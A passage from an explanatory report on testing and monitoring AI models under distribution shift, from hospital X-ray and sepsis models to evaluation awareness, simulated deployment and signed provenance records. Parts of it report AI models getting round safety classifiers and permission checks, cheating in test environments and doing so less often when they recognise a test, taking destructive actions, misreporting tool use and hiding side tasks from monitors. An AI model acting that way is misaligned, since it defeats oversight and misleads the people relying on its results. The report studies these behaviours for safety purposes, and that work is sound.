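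The high combined score came largely from differences between the hospitals. Most of the patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and most of those without it came from NIH. Based on the published numbers, about 73% of the pairs used to compute AUC in the combined test set consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed that ranking patients only by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

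A network trained to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but most other regions of the image also contained enough information to identify the hospital. Another network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. It made no mistakes on over 6,000 test images, probably because the departments used machines from different manufacturers.

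To test whether the pneumonia models used such clues, Zech and colleagues selected groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained a model on each group.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
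| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When there was no link between a patient's hospital and whether they had pneumonia, the model did about equally well in all three places. The stronger the link, the better the model did on familiar hospitals, but this advantage did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 patients there had pneumonia; the 95% interval for the balanced group, for example, runs from 0.645 to 0.819. Even so, the gaps between familiar and new hospitals in the other four groups were too large to attribute to chance.

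The hospitals also differed in other ways, and the researchers could not fully separate the effects. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, while many at Mount Sinai were too ill to go to the radiology department. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. In this case, though, the main error was in the original validation, and scoring each hospital separately would have revealed it before anyone tested the model in Indiana.

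### Unchanged models over time

Conditions can change even at the hospital where a model was developed. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) describes a test of an existing model on a larger, more recent set of X-rays. On standard images cropped to the relevant area, its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Many patients had been vaccinated by then, and the researchers also considered changes in age, sex and severity of illness as possible explanations. They suggest that the model may simply not have generalized well, so the fall does not establish that the disease or the patients had changed.

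Other models have been more stable. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score for patients across the country. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) reports that the score's performance drifted relatively little between 2016 and 2019. The researchers treated the following period, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, as a separate case of sudden change. They caution that hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing methods of care might see greater gradual drift.

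Some models also do well in new settings. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke University on records of 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, a much narrower range than that of Epic's 2018 model. The share of correct alerts was modest, roughly 18% to 25% when averaged over the possible alert thresholds. Because the study was retrospective, it shows how well the model ranked these patients but not whether using it would have improved their care.

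Outside medicine, companies can usually update a model whenever they like, so a fixed model is less likely to stay in use long enough for anyone to measure its decline. Miller and colleagues provide partial evidence by testing satellite-image classifiers on pictures from later years, but these were research models tested on a benchmark, and the results do not show how a deployed model's performance changes from year to year.

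### What field studies can establish

A field study measures a model's errors on the patients it would serve. Unlike the theoretical bounds, its result does not depend on an assumption about how much those patients resemble earlier ones. Explaining the errors is harder, because researchers can attribute a fall in performance to the new setting only if they define the disease and count alerts the same way in both places. The comparison of Epic's 2018 model across four health systems comes close to this standard, but the comparison between Michigan's result and Epic's own figures does not.

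Using a model can also change the data that researchers judge it by. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. A sepsis alert might prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after the new version came into use, so this effect was probably small. Their definition still left out untreated patients with sepsis, so an alert for one of them would not count as correct.

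Published studies are also a poor guide to how often models fail, because a widely used product that performs badly makes a more striking paper than one that works as expected. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis treatment, says that results as strong as those of Duke's model are uncommon, but this could be partly because few models have been tested at several sites. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that Mayo Clinic has deployed 17 of its own radiology algorithms, and that the literature contains few practical accounts of monitoring such algorithms.

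Later accounts can also exaggerate failures. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* (2021) states that image problems halted the large Thai eye study and that the system performed poorly. The results that Raumviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022 contradict the claim about performance.

### Failures that every copy would share

A field study usually tests only one trained model, so it cannot show whether another model trained the same way would also have failed. Researchers would have to test several models, trained the same way but with different random seeds, at the new hospital to distinguish the structural faults that D'Amour and colleagues describe from underspecification.

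Epic's 2018 model was a penalized regression. Fitting one usually leads to a single best set of coefficients for a given dataset and penalty, so the seed makes little or no difference. Retraining on the same records would probably have produced nearly the same model with the same weaknesses. A detailed provenance record that listed billing codes as the training labels and antibiotics as an input would have given an informed hospital reason to doubt the reported AUC. But the hospital would still have had to test the model on its own patients to find out how much lower the true figure was.

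Every copy of the X-ray models would probably share their shortcut, as with the skin-cancer classifier's reliance on ink. Zech and colleagues saw the same pattern in all four unbalanced groups, and the misleading advantage disappeared when they balanced the data.

Google's retinal system could fail because of its strict standard for image quality and also because of its particular training run. Any copy with the same standard would reject many photographs taken in dim rooms. Ten retrained versions of a retinal model also performed differently on images from an unfamiliar camera, so the training run may affect which patients a clinic refers.

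Every hospital using Epic's 2018 model had the same coefficients, so Michigan's findings were a reasonable warning to all of them. With the newer version, a poor result at another hospital could come from the shared design, that hospital's patients or its local tuning. A hospital that has tuned its own copy therefore has to test that copy on its own patients.

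## What tests before release can establish

If a hospital tests a sepsis model on a random sample of the patients it will serve, it can use ordinary statistics to estimate a likely range for the model's error rate on the remaining patients. Signatures and provenance records cannot provide this estimate.

A test measures a whole system, so it can detect differences that a hash of the weights cannot. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block some requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Each section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) therefore specifies which of the two the company tested. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions.

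Developers of general-purpose models have a harder task than the hospital because they can't draw a random sample of future requests. They also worry about failures too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary size.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to build a stress test.

A stratified test divides examples into groups, such as languages, and compares the model's scores across them. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and it runs separate multilingual tests. Small groups make such comparisons difficult. If a test has 1,000 questions but only 50 in Swahili, and the model gets 35 of those right, its Swahili score is 70%, but its true accuracy in Swahili could plausibly be from about 57% to 83%. A developer who wants a more precise figure has to collect more Swahili questions than a random sample would contain.

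A shifted test uses inputs that differ from the usual ones in a particular way. The tester can alter existing inputs or collect new ones under different conditions. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request sent by itself but comply with it after a long conversation. Anthropic tests both situations. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but in longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Someone who had run only the first test might have expected it to do worse in longer conversations too.

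A contrastive test compares a model's responses to matched versions of one input. A tester could ask a chatbot whether a patient with certain symptoms should go to the hospital, then ask again with only the patient's surname changed. The tester should repeat each version many times, because a model's answers vary even when the input is identical. If the advice consistently depends on the surname, some of it must be wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing the right advice, which helps when correct answers are hard to obtain. However, the test cannot detect bad advice that is the same for every surname.

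### How rare a failure tests can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests, drawn from the same distribution as real use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The highest rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures is the 95% upper bound. For $n$ tests,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

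because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound for 3,000 tests is therefore about 0.1%.

If people use the model ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure. The tests must also be independent. Asking 30 questions in 100 wordings each may provide little more information than asking each question once.

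Developers have found failures rarer than this. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, 3,000 tests would have only about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

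The bound also becomes weaker if real inputs differ from test inputs. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in testing, $Q(x)$ its probability in use and $r(x)$ the chance that the model fails on it. If no input is more than 20 times as common in use as in testing, then

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x) \;\le\; 20 \sum_x P(x)\,r(x).$$

The upper bound rises from 0.1% to 2%, or 200,000 failures a day. The true rate would reach 2% only if the failures were concentrated on the inputs most underrepresented in testing. For instance, a model might fail only on questions about inheritance law, which could make up 0.1% of the tests but 2% of real requests.

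Some inputs may never occur in testing. Suppose 1% of real requests concern a product that came out after the tests. The model could fail on every one of them without changing the test results. The overall bound is then 3%, and there is no bound for questions about the new product. The developer can't get either the 20 or the 1% from the test results, because both depend on what people will ask.

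Developers can find more failures by searching for them, for example by having another model write prompts likely to cause them. But finding a failure this way does not show how often it will happen. A search can turn up a prompt that no user would write, and it can miss common failures if it covers the wrong kinds of prompts.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Tests can reveal more if the developer measures how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to do this, developed mostly at Anthropic. A model may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. The researchers use the term "elicitation probability" for the share of responses to a prompt that show the unwanted behavior. A tester who samples only one response per prompt will probably see only refusals, even though some prompts are much more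 dangerous than others.

Let $q_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln q_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

and it estimates the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. A standard result in statistics gives some reason to expect this pattern among extreme values, but it does not guarantee it.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The top 1% each have at least a $10^{-6}$ probability of eliciting the behavior being tested for, and the top 0.1% have at least a $10^{-4}$ probability. The size of the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, as the prompts became ten times rarer. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity, it will be about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The developer should then expect one prompt among 100,000 to elicit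 the behavior about once in 60 tries, even though the worst prompt in the test did so only about once in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of prompts could predict the worst result from a larger set, using Claude models from 2024 and prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

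Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but it doesn't count responses that give the same instructions in different words. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. Three times out of four in that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

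The worst prompt is not the only danger. If each of $n$ prompts is used once, the chance of at least one bad response is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. With 100,000 prompts that each work once in 100,000 tries, this chance is about 63%. An attacker can therefore succeed without a reliable prompt, simply by trying many unreliable ones.

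This kind of forecast can extend further than the $3/n$ bound, but it requires an additional assumption about the shape of the distribution. Both methods assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and they warn that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. They expect the method to work for the billions of prompts that a popular model receives, but their largest simulated deployments had hundreds of thousands.

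### Tests that a model can recognize

A test input may also differ from a real one in ways that affect the model's behavior. If the two inputs match token for token, the same system has the same probability of giving any particular response, whether or not anyone is testing it. But most tests contain clues that they are tests. The task may be unusually neat, the company may have an invented name, or the instructions may resemble an exam. A model could behave better when it picks up such clues than when it doesn't.

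In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and programming sessions, then asked the models up to five questions about each record, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. They scored each model by AUC, here the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

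Part of such a score can come from features unrelated to testing. In one experiment, all the judges tended to see conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The identity of the model that wrote the conversation explained 11% of the variance in the ratings. Replacing the ends of the conversations with text from other models did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family as the model under test, and offer a partial statistical correction for when these are unavailable.

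OpenAI has an advantage here because it can use its own customers' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT use. Obvious clues that a record came from a test included exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabeled seemed to involve users informally testing the model or asking for help with homework.

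These figures come from asking models directly, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may not mention it in its reasoning while working. GPT-5.2 labeled 99.9% of records from a mathematics competition as tests, but researchers found no cases where its reasoning during the competition mentioned a test of its alignment. Its reasoning did mention one in 27% of records from tests for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) and in 0.018% of records from real use. Mentions of testing have also become more common in some newer models, and Anthropic found them significantly more often in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessors.

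### Whether recognition changes behavior

If a model recognizes a test but behaves as it would have anyway, the result is still valid. Matched pairs of prompts are a good way to check this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line in the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but it hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it.

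The drop is large, but the experiment covers only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model it is being tested also differs from letting it work that out. More troublingly, peralice observed that Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of environments designed as traps, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but did cheat on a programming task with unintended exploitable flaws. It may therefore have cheated less in the traps partly because it recognized them.

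Interpretability researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. In a method called steering, they find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, then strengthen or suppress them while the model runs. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card for that model, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing patterns related to being tested led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The model became more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist with misuse, though other tests showed limited effects.

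Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests because it is less likely to suspect that it is being tested. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same with a suspicious request from a real user. According to the commentary, it should not be difficult to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to suppress the same patterns during real misuse attempts. If the model then became more willing to help, that would support the second explanation.

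The main disagreement is about how much a model's awareness of testing should reduce confidence in the tests. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that awareness of testing and reasoning about grading appeared to have only modest effects on behavior but were trends worth watching. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal measurements linked awareness of testing to some choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) finds this account inadequate because Anthropic doesn't say whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

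The 43% figure alone is compatible with either a small or a large effect. Suppose the model misbehaved in 2% of the audit transcripts and awareness prevented every failure in the 43% where it played a part. All the failures then occurred in the other 57%, at a rate of 3.5%. If the two groups of scenarios were equally likely to elicit misbehavior, the overall rate without awareness would also have been 3.5%, less than double the measured rate. But if the model mainly recognized as tests the scenarios in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the rate could have been as high as 45%.

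Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in deployment. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has concluded that nothing in the simulation has real consequences. In tests of ability, a model might deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing failure rates from matched tests with and without clues that the model is being tested.

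### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can reuse what people have already asked instead of trying to write more realistic tests. OpenAI says that many of its usual tests draw on customers' conversations. But companies often choose such examples because an earlier model handled them badly, so the results don't show how often failures will occur in general.

Williams and colleagues instead took a random sample of conversations with an existing model, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improvements, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. They then used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehavior and a grading model to measure the rates of known ones. After the new model's release, they used the same grader on real conversations and compared the rates.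 They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The simulations were good at predicting large changes. In 13 comparisons, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

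The simulation's forecasts were less impressive when compared with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. The simple forecast was hard to improve on because many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation did better in eight. The researchers finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved their software after the model's release.

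The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2. To find out why forecasts like this went wrong, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own release. Because these conversations came from the right period, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated and real systems.

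Most of the largest errors were of this kind. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. In this case, changes in what users asked mattered less than the software around the model. This is encouraging for a company that updates a chatbot every few months, but it gives little indication of what would happen if people began using the model for something new.

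Recreating the software is especially difficult for models that act on other systems. A programming agent might change files or send network requests, and developers don't want an untested model to do that on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

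Reusing real conversations also makes tests harder for a model to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

Outside evaluators generally can't use this approach in full because, as OpenAI explains, user conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried it on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior, they were right 64% of the time, which is better than chance but probably not good enough for a decision about release.

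Even a large random sample is unlikely to contain very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest that future versions could include more of the riskier conversations, then adjust the estimated rates to account for the oversampling. This still wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a new ability or tool missing from the old conversations.

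### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability can sometimes distinguish between models that produce the same text for different reasons. One of its simplest tools is a linear probe. Researchers record a model's internal activity $h(x)$, a long list of numbers, while it reads an input $x$. They then calculate

$$s(x) = w^{\mathsf{T}} h(x) + b,$$

choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score is high for one group of examples and low for another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about the difference, though this does not establish that the models used it.

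Measurements like these can reveal suspicions that a model does not put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal measurements indicated awareness of being tested in 6.8% of conversation turns, while the model's text revealed it in only 1.1%. The measurements alone would also have missed some cases, because in 0.8% of turns the model mentioned testing without a clear internal sign of it. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

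Internal evidence can also help explain a failure and predict later behavior. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. According to Anthropic, its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If a model deletes a file because it misunderstood an instruction, clearer instructions may solve the problem. They are less likely to help if the model knew it shouldn't delete the file and did so anyway.

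Such evidence may become more important if models' written reasoning becomes less reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected, which it treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic also tests whether its models can deliberately take an action only very rarely. A model with this ability could misbehave so seldom that a test of ordinary size would probably miss it.

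However, a probe is a small classifier trained on examples. Its accuracy on new inputs depends on how closely they resemble those examples, so distribution shift affects the probe as well as the model. A probe for test awareness might have learned to detect exam-style formatting and fail on a subtle test that has none. Suppressing a pattern can also fail, because the model may represent the same concept in more than one way. In the experiments on Opus 4.6, steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but by some measures it had little effect on awareness that the model did not express.

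Researchers also have to decide which concepts to look for, so they can miss a cause of failure nobody has thought of. These methods require access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted service don't have. Even full access doesn't guarantee success, as Yang and Park found when they tried to identify the best of their city models in advance.

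## Monitoring after release and tying results to the exact system

Tests before release can't include future requests, and they can't fully show how users will react to a model's answers or how its servers will behave under millions of users. A company can observe these things only while people use the system, so some users may get bad answers before anyone notices a problem. The company can limit the damage by releasing a new version gradually.

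### From silent trials to user reports

The safest way to start is to run the new version in the background. Both versions receive each real request, but users see only the old version's answers. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model silently in a similar way. Engineers can detect crashes, slow responses and changed answers within hours or days. The added privacy risk is small if the company already handles the requests, although it now has a second set of answers to protect. The method works less well for long conversations, because a user's second message responds to the old version's first answer. If the model can take actions, such as issuing refunds, engineers have to block the new version's actions, so they can't see what would have followed.

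The company can then release the new version to a small group, perhaps 1% of users, to see how whole conversations develop and how people react. Suppose 2% of conversations with the old version end in a complaint, compared with 3% for the new one. With 2,000 conversations per version, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points from chance alone, so the increase is only suggestive. With 10,000 per version, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 points, and the increase is clear. If the company has 100,000 conversations a day, the 1% group needs ten days to reach 10,000. But a severe fault that takes a day to notice affects 1,000 conversations instead of 100,000. Subtle faults can still get through, as they did at Anthropic in 2025.

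After the full release, the company or an outsider can keep sending the live service questions with known answers. Gao and colleagues send short requests every five minutes and record speed, errors and a hash of each response. They also run small tests of mathematics, programming and instruction-following every day, and a full set every week. A changed response hash proves little by itself, because an answer can change with the number of other people using the server. The choice of questions also matters. Mathematics and programming tests revealed a gap between 8-bit and 16-bit endpoints that quick general-knowledge tests missed. Repeated tests use no private data and can detect a changed system within minutes or days, but they can't detect a change in what users ask.

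Reviewers can find failures that nobody wrote a test for by reading a random sample of real conversations. If 1% of conversations contain a failure, a reviewer who reads 500 a week will almost certainly find one in the first week. At a rate of 0.01%, finding one takes about 20 weeks on average. Reading conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, and removing their names only partly solves this. A grading model can replace most human readers, but it makes its own mistakes, as the automated judge did in Chang and colleagues' refusal experiments.

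User reports can come from any conversation, and nobody has to read the rest. But the harm has already happened by the time a report arrives, and reports cover only what users notice. A customer may spot a Thai word in an English answer immediately, but not learn that the assistant misstated a refund rule until the money fails to arrive. Anthropic found that even visible faults can take weeks to stand out from ordinary complaints.

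### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Most live requests don't come with a correct answer. The makers of the bird app can see that it answered "robin", but not which bird was at the feeder.

They can at least check whether the photographs have changed, for example by training a classifier to tell this month's photographs from those in the test set. Even if the classifier succeeds, the app may still be as accurate as before, because a new phone camera could make the photographs easy to tell apart without making the birds harder to recognize.

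The makers can go further and adjust their old test results to the new mix of photographs. If $c_i$ is 1 when the app was right about test photograph $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_i)}\, c_i,$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ measure how common such photographs were in testing and are now. The app got 96% of summer pictures right and 60% of winter ones. If half of this month's pictures are winter ones, the estimate is 78%. But this is correct only if the app still gets 60% of winter pictures right. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that such methods commonly assume covariate shift. In practice, a change in the population can coincide with faulty data.

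Another approach uses the model's own confidence. If a classifier is 90% confident on average, one might expect it to be right 90% of the time, but neural networks are usually overconfident. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, build on a common correction that divides the model's scores $z$ by a "temperature" $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

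$$q = \max_j \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

If two classes score 3 and 0, the confidence is 95% at $T = 1$ and 82% at $T = 2$. Developers choose $T$ so that average confidence matches accuracy on labeled examples from the old setting. They then average the corrected confidence over the new inputs.

A single temperature can hide differences between classes. A model trained mostly on healthy patients tends to be overconfident when it predicts "healthy" and underconfident when it predicts "ill". Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each class and combine several measures of confidence. They tested the method on six tasks in 6,572 settings, focusing on changes in how images are taken. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced the error of the estimates by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in tasks that involve marking regions of an image.

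The correction comes from the old setting, so it can be wrong in a new one. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that the match between confidence and accuracy gets worse when the setting changes, even when the model keeps some of its accuracy.

Disagreement between models puts a lower limit on their average error rate. Suppose two copies of the bird app, trained with different seeds, disagree on 20% of new photographs. At least one copy is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 20% and average at least 10%. The true average may be much higher, because the copies can make the same mistake. To estimate accuracy from agreement, the makers have to assume something about those shared mistakes.

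In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for making such estimates on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, 27 of which contain images. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracy, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows results for Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold, for a method based on agreement between models, and for all ten methods together.

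| New inputs | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially damaged photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects against new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions (FMoW) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
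| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Portraits of blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial damage, which earlier studies had used most. They were much less reliable for the new hospital and for subgroups of people, where a monitor might matter most. A negative correlation means that models with better predicted scores tended to be less accurate.

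Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains the failures on subgroups. Nearly all the blond people in the CelebA training data are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. The estimates no longer failed when the researchers tested ordinary image categories without such misleading clues.

These correlations measure how well a method ranks models, but a company monitoring a single model needs to know that model's accuracy. A method could rank every model correctly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 20 points. Nearly all the evidence concerns classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. It isn't clear how well the results carry over to a chatbot, whose answer can be partly right, or correct but useless.

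Companies can still use these estimates as inexpensive alarms. If an estimate falls, reviewers should find the right answers for a random sample of recent inputs and measure accuracy directly. They should also do this occasionally when the estimate is steady, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

### A combined record for a customer-service assistant

A test result applies to a particular set of weights, serving stack, harness and range of inputs on a particular date, and may no longer apply if the system changes. Koch proposes accepting evidence only when its recorded hash exactly matches the system's and the evidence is still current. Each item also lists what would invalidate it, such as a change in the requirements, tools, model or hardware. If nobody knows whether one of these has changed, Koch does not assume it has stayed the same, and for riskier work the uncertainty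 means more retesting.

For example, an online furniture shop might run an open model on its own servers to answer customers' questions. On November 2, 2026, its staff replay 1,200 randomly chosen recent questions and find errors in 36 answers, or 3%. Allowing for chance, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 4%. The shop signs the following record.

| Part | What the record contains | What triggers new tests |
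|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the 8-bit file that the servers load | Any mismatch: repeat all 1,200 questions |
| Serving stack | Hashes of the serving program and settings; type of processor | Any mismatch: repeat all 1,200 questions |
| Harness | Hashes of the system prompt, tools and returns policy | Any mismatch: ask 300 questions on the affected subjects |
| Inputs | Hash of the test questions; their languages and subjects | Over 5% of a week's messages in an untested language or on an untested subject: collect and test new questions |
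| Result | 36 errors in 1,200 answers; the rules for judging them | Over 5% errors in a monthly review of 400 conversations: investigate and repeat the full test |
| Date | November 2, 2026 | After 90 days: repeat the test with recent questions |

The servers compare the hashes whenever they start and whenever someone changes a setting. If an engineer installs a new version of the serving program, its hash won't match, so the servers keep running the old version until the new one passes the full test. Without the hash, the shop might keep quoting the 3% figure for a system that nobody had tested.

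In December, the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60. If someone updates the policy file, its hash changes and the staff test the assistant on 300 questions about returns, with the correct answers updated. If nobody updates the file, every hash still matches, and the assistant keeps telling customers they have 30 days until a customer or reviewer notices the mistake.

The shop also begins delivering to France, and soon 8% of messages are in French. Every hash still matches, but the share of French messages triggers a new test. The 3% figure still applies to the English questions on which the shop measured it.

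The monthly review can detect problems that the shop didn't anticipate. If the true error rate stays at 3%, a sample of 400 will exceed the 5% limit by chance only about once in 100 months. If the true rate rises to 8%, the sample will exceed the limit about 98% of the time.

The shop uses a smaller test for the harness because many changes to a prompt are harmless, like the two extra line breaks that OpenAI found in Codex. But a 300-question test cannot reliably distinguish a 3% error rate from a 4% one. For an important change, the shop should also release the new version to a small group first.

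If errors increase while every hash still matches, engineers can look for changes in the questions or the shop's rules, or for an intermittent fault. Customers of a hosted model can't check hashes, so they have to rely on the provider's version names and repeated tests, which are weaker evidence that the system has stayed the same.

### Proving which model received a score

An outsider who reads a laboratory's test record still has to trust that its staff ran the test honestly. The laboratory could, for example, test one model and publish the score under another's name. If the weights are secret, outsiders can't repeat the test to check.

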